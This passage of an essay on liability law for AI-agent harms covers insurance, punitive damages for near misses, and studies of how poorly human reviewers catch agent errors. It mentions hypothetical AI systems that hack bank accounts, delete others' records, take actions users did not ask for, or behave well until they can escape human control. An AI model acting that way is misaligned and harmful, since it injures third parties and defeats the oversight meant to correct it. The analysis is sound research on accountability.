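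A simpler rule would let people run agents only if they had enough assets to pay for the possible harm. It would not weaken anyone's reason to take care, but it would exclude many people who should run them. A hobbyist with $5,000 could not launch a run worth $50, even though its total cost is $6. Shavell shows that, because of such exclusions, the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. With compulsory insurance, the hobbyist would need only the $4 premium, though an insurer might not bother to sell such a small policy.

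Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises the cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. That seems most likely when victims are also customers, who pay for the insurance through higher prices. The invoice debtor bought nothing from the firm, so the warning seems less relevant to that case.

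### What insurers were offering in 2026

Until recently, many business insurance policies covered AI without mentioning it. The law firm Fenwick says in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that insurers have been moving away from this "silent AI" cover. Agent Liability EU's *AI Policy Exclusions* reports that Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, filed three AI endorsements (changes an insurer can attach to a policy) for use from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use them, so two firms using the same agent may have very different cover.

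Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) says that new standard exclusions in general liability policies apply to both bodily and personal injury. In these policies, "personal injury" usually includes defamation, which is the invoice debtor's best claim. The firm's cyber policy may not help either. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* advises companies to ask whether their cover still applies when their own AI causes the loss without an attacker. It adds that it took about a decade of claims to settle what cyber insurance wording meant, and that AI wording is only in its second year.

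Insurers are also selling separate AI policies, and *AEye on Coverage* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, compares this with how they handled pollution and cyber risks. Jones Day thinks many traditional policies should still cover AI losses, but warns that a business may lose that cover at its next renewal. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said that clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. It also cites a report by AIUC, which insures AI agents and expects disputes over which policy should pay. For example, a business might blame the developer, and the developer might reply that the business set the agent up badly.

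An exclusion gives a wealthy operator more reason to supervise, because the operator then bears the loss itself. If the operator is a five-person firm with little in the bank, the main effect may be that the debtor wins $60,000 and cannot collect it.

### Other ways to reach the operator

Shavell suggests extending liability to parties that have assets and can influence the person who causes the harm. If the developer had to pay the $19,000 that an operator with $1,000 cannot, it would expect to pay $19 for each unchecked run and $3.80 for each checked one. It could therefore save up to $15.20 a run by making the operator check, perhaps by refusing to run an agent whose approval settings were off. However, developers would charge careful customers more or turn small ones away. Developer liability also does little to improve supervision if the operator runs a downloaded model on its own computer,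 where the developer cannot control it.

Agent identifiers would help victims who cannot find the operator. Each agent could carry a code linked to a registered person or firm, like a car's number plate. If this raised the share of victims who can sue from one in twenty to one in four, the operator would start making spot checks under either rule, and the total cost of a run would fall from $20 to $6. The scheme would be worth having if it cost less than $14 a run. But people with good reasons for anonymity would lose it, and the least careful operators would be the most likely to remove the code. Websites could respond by refusing agents without one.

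A duty to keep records would also help, especially if somebody other than the operator holds a copy. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer offering a model through its own servers can log how people use it, whereas victims of an attack with a downloadable model may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. He worries that this rewards developers for the riskier kind of release. It could also lead an operator that fears lawsuits to choose a downloadable model.

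Legislatures sometimes cap damages to make an industry easier to insure. Dari Mattiacci (2003) treats a legal cap and a shortage of assets as the same kind of limit. With a $2,000 cap, even the richest operator has no more reason to check than an operator with $2,000. A firm can create its own cap by running its agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Courts can sometimes make the parent company pay, but American courts do so reluctantly.

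Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, as Shavell observes, but it is expensive. Since most serious crimes require at least recklessness, a poor operator who was merely careless would usually not face prison. Victims of such operators may need a public fund. Some American states have funds that pay people injured by uninsured drivers, and Haykel describes no-fault compensation as a "net" for victims of agents. A fund pays even when nobody can find the operator, but it gives operators no reason to supervise their agents unless their contributions depend on how risky those agents are.

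### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

No insurer could cover the worst harms. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil put the largest available policies at about $10 billion. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. He instead proposes punitive damages for near misses, which would charge companies for the risk of catastrophe when their systems cause a smaller, related harm. The Hugging Face breach might qualify if a court found that the same agents could have done something far worse.

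Weil gives a formula for each victim's share in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from outcomes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system. CP is this victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total for all victims. EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average for all the injuries. EP is 1 if halving the chance of the injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it would reduce that risk by 10%.

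In the drug trial described earlier, victims with equal losses would receive equal shares if their injuries were equally informative. A patient harmed by the system's bad arithmetic would receive much less than a patient the system deceived, because fixing the arithmetic would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

The company pays N in total, however many victims there are. If N is $2 billion, a hundred equal victims would receive $20 million each, and ten would receive $200 million each. Preventing some of the small harms therefore doesn't reduce a company's punitive damages, but preventing every near miss avoids them completely. Weil concedes in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might suppress the warning signs without making a catastrophe much less likely. He responds by giving EP a lot of weight, which helps to divide the money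 among victims but does nothing if there are no victims. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he accepts that the scheme would fail for catastrophes that are unlikely to come with a warning. Noema describes one such case, in which a system behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control.

Valuation is a serious problem because the least certain number can dominate the award. On the podcast, Weil imagined a system with a 0.01% risk of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million risk of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the first risk is worth $1 billion. The second is worth $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive. If the jury thought the chance of extinction was one in ten million, that $80 billion would become $8 billion. The higher total would also be far more than any insurer would cover, so a defendant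 might be unable to pay even the punitive damages.

Weil replies that researchers could test whether a model is capable of particular catastrophic acts and how likely it is to attempt them. Juries could then choose a figure within the range that reasonable experts support. He doesn't think each figure needs to be accurate as long as juries are not biased in one direction, because companies will respond to what they expect to pay on average. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such unpredictable awards would make companies more careful, and suggests they might see spending on good lawyers as less risky than spending on safety. Judges would also tend to reduce the highest awards and leave the lowest alone, which would make the average too low.

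Due process may be harder to overcome. Trout calls the proposed use of punitive damages unprecedented and says it may be unconstitutional. Weil acknowledges the existing limits on punitive damages but says a legislature could enact a formula that juries would have to follow. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness and give companies notice of what they might owe, but it could not override the Constitution.

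The Supreme Court's precedents give him some support. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that potential harm counts only if it is harm to the plaintiff. Juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all of N is harm to such people.

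Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee before each large training run, in return for covering disasters that insurers cannot. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in a regular survey that rewards honest answers. The government could not compensate anyone after extinction, but it would already have collected the fee, so developers would still have a reason to reduce the risk. But only developers would be liable for these risks, so an operator would have no reason to supervise its agents more closely unless the developer required it.

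## Do liability rules change behaviour?

The predictions about spot checks assume that operators respond to the prospect of paying damages and that their checks prevent harm. No published study appears to have tested the first assumption for operators of AI agents. Several experiments from 2026 are relevant to the second. Older studies of workplaces and roads show what happened when legislatures changed who had to pay for accidents.

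### How operators supervise now

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that people who had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

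Anthropic thinks that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead watch for times when they need to step in. That is plausible, but most interruptions seem to have been about getting the work done. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither reason suggests that anyone was watching for harm to strangers.

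People also supervise less when the task is harder. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. By that standard, the invoice firm's weekly check was unusually light supervision.

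By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same people rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. But 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

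That month, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Operators on those plans no longer have to choose to skip manual approval, a choice they might have to explain in court. No liability rule had changed, so a developer's defaults may affect supervision faster than the law does.

These figures cover one developer's customers, many of them programmers. They do not show whether anyone expected to be liable for what the agent did.

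### Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Before changing the default, Anthropic paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the testers were not working on their own projects.

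Independent experiments also found that people miss a lot, though less than in Anthropic's test. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without software jobs supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible tests.

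| Study | Reviewers | How common the errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 34 people who decided on every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary approval request | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew some Python | Hidden faults in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% |

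Reviewers did worst where errors were rarest, and errors are presumably even rarer in everyday use. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause.

These rates matter for the earlier calculation, in which a $2 spot check cut expected harm from $20 to $4 a run, a reduction of 80%. If a check prevents only 13.6% of the harm, it saves $2.72, just $0.72 more than it costs. If it prevents 5%, it saves $1, and even an operator liable for all the harm is better off without it. Strict liability would then give the operator a reason to buy an automatic block or run fewer agents, but not to pay someone to approve the agent's actions.

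Better information helps people reject unsafe actions, though they take longer to decide. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw an ordinary approval request approved 55% of the unsafe actions. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log approved 32.5%. Those whose display linked the relevant earlier steps to the pending action approved 24.2%, but the difference between the linked display and the full log could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary request and 33 seconds with the linked display. People also refused legitimate requests slightly more often.

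Written rules did worse than case-by-case approval in Yan's experiment. Another 35 people set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of unrequested actions, but felt about as much in control as everyone else. Some of them joined in a later recruitment round with no comparison group, so the gap is less certain than in a fully randomised trial. Still, a court should be wary of treating a permission policy as proof of supervision.

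Liability can only make operators check more if they realise that their checking is poor. Dissanayake and colleagues found that in 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but a lawsuit that ends three years after the harm seems unlikely to keep operators alert.

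None of these experiments made reviewers pay for harm they let through, as a liability rule would. People who stood to lose $20,000 might read more carefully. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the broader criticism that most studies of oversight either use artificial checking tasks or are largely conceptual.

### Do instructions change who gets the blame?

The amount operators expect to pay also depends on how jurors see them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. The second varied what the user had asked for. Just over 50 people read each version and rated the user and the AI separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

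| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants blamed users much more when they had ordered the harm. But users who had asked only for money still received substantial blame, so these participants were not applying an intent-based standard. The experiment cannot separate intent from control, because the user who ordered the hacking both wanted a crime and chose the method. A closer test of the invoice case would keep the goal the same and compare instructions to act "politely and lawfully" with instructions to do "whatever it takes".

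The story's description of the technology also affected blame. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this reduced blame for the user from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing differently, and a defence lawyer could use that finding. In the fourth experiment, adding a careless developer also reduced the blame on such a user, even though in the story the user had left the system unsupervised. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly whether it had ignored worrying test results or never run the tests, whereas an intent rule would be more lenient if it had never run them.

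Someone may think an operator is only half to blame and still want it to pay in full. Lima and colleagues asked about payment in 2023, and report in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

### When jurors can no longer blame the AI

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports a November 2026 experiment in which 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, acted as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases involving a $100,000 loss. In one case, which is close to the invoice example, a restaurant owner shares a server with a neighbour's electronics shop, gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix a slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes the shop's records. The shop's owner had twice ignored advice to back them up.

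Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the operator (the study's "user"), the developer (its "deployer") and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. At first, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one case. In the server case, 37% of the answers included some fault for the AI.

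If developers were liable for their systems as employers are for their staff, the AI's share of the fault would pass to the developer. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), at least some of that share went instead to the operator (31 answers), the victim (23) or both (17). Part of this shift is arithmetic, since removing one party increases everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, the operator or the victim still received extra fault in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

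Three participants show the difference. In a case about a leaked manuscript, all three at first put 40% of the fault on the developer, 35% on the operator, 15% on the AI and 10% on the victim. The last column assumes that compensation falls by the victim's share of the fault and that both defendants can pay.

| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Developer | Operator | Victim receives |
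|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the developer | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Increased every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Moved fault to the victim and the operator | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The third participant's answer would cost the victim $15,000 more than the first's. It would also give operators more reason to supervise and developers less reason to fix their models. The study had no control group that divided the fault twice without being told that the AI could not be at fault, so some participants may have changed their answers only because they reconsidered.

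The final phase tested "liability cliffs", the study's term for points where a small change in fault has a large effect on payment. Contributory negligence and joint and several liability have such cliffs at the first 1% of fault. Milder versions of these rules have them at 50% for a victim and at 51% for a defendant. The researchers explained one of these rules to some participants and showed them what each division of fault would mean in dollars.

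Few participants changed their findings to get a different result. Ten of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) from people who had not learned of a cliff. Nine of those ten helped the victim. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect on its own, but together they made an outcome on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the developer's share from 10% to 51%. Participants who explained such changes cited the facts of the case rather than the money.

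This should mildly reassure legislators who want joint and several liability, because it suggests that jurors would rarely invent fault to reach a rich defendant. But real jurors deliberate together and hear from lawyers, and for some of the rules, most answers were too far from the threshold to test its effect well. All four cases involved unintentional harm, so the study cannot show how an operator's intent would affect the shares of fault.

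### Workers' compensation

The most direct evidence on whether liability affects safety comes from times and places where the law differed. From 1911 onwards, American states replaced negligence suits by injured workers with workers' compensation, a form of strict liability with limited damages. Employers pay fixed benefits whoever was at fault.

*Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) compared workplace death rates across industries and states with different levels of benefits, and estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Deaths are a better measure than injuries here, because generous benefits also encourage workers to report injuries they would otherwise have ignored. The main worry is that states with generous benefits may also have had stronger unions or stricter inspectors, which could also have reduced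 deaths. The estimate also extrapolates from differences between moderate and generous benefits to having no benefits at all.

James Chelius, in *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (1976), found that deaths from machinery fell after states replaced negligence rules with workers' compensation. Price Fishback, in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987), found that deaths in coal mines rose after the same change. Fishback argued that employers could do little to make miners careful, because miners worked in scattered underground rooms that a foreman might visit once a day. He also argued that miners who earned more by working faster had less to fear from an injury once compensation was certain.

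The invoice agent also worked out of sight and was checked even less often than the miners. But it had no injury to be compensated for, and its operator could have blocked a folder or required approval without being there to supervise. The factory result therefore seems the better guide where operators can set effective limits, while the coal result is a warning about jobs where occasional checks are the only safeguard.

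### No-fault car insurance

In the 1970s, about sixteen American states reduced drivers' liability by passing no-fault laws. Under these laws, injured people claimed from their own insurer and could sue the other driver only if the injury was serious enough. If liability makes drivers careful, the laws should have led to more crashes.

*The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss, 2001) found higher rates of fatal accidents in no-fault states, after trying to correct for the fact that states choose their own laws. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, 2004) used data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, and estimated that no-fault laws increased road deaths by roughly 6 to 10%. It also found that deaths rose as more drivers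 became insured, which fits the earlier prediction that people take less care once insured if the insurer cannot observe how careful they are.

A 2001 study by David Loughran of RAND, a research institute, found no clear effect of no-fault laws on fatal accidents. One reason to doubt such an effect is that the families of people killed on the road could usually still sue, so the laws hardly changed liability for the accidents these studies counted. To raise deaths, the laws would have had to make drivers less careful in general. States also changed speed limits and drink-driving laws during the same decades, and correcting for this requires assumptions that are hard to check.

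The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to agents. A careless driver risks death, prison and a wrecked car whatever the liability rule, so the threat of paying damages adds only a little to the reasons to drive well. The invoice firm risked none of these when its agent wrote to a stranger's clients, so liability could be its main reason to be careful. But the effect on firms could also be smaller, because drivers know that crashes happen, while many small firms may not know what an agent can do or which rule applies to them.

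### What a test on agents would need

A laboratory experiment could come first. Researchers would give people a budget and an agent that occasionally harms a third party, randomly assign them an intent, negligence or strict liability rule, and deduct any damages from their pay. Sessions would have to be long and harmful actions rare, since reviewers seem to do worse under those conditions. The researchers would need to record how often each person checked the agent, how much access they granted it and how many runs they launched. If they recorded only the checking, they would miss the predicted fall in low-value runs under strict liability.

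A field study would be more convincing but would have to be much larger. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 5,000, researchers would need about 15,000 runs under each rule, and more in practice because runs by the same operator tend to resemble each other. Developers that host agents have that many runs and can already see approval settings, but the harm may appear only in the victim's records.

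If one state adopted strict liability for operators and its neighbours did not, researchers could compare how closely operators supervised their agents in each state before and after the change. A federal law that took effect everywhere at once would leave them without a comparison group, unless it exempted some operators or began with the largest. They would also have to check that no developer changed its default approval settings in the same month.
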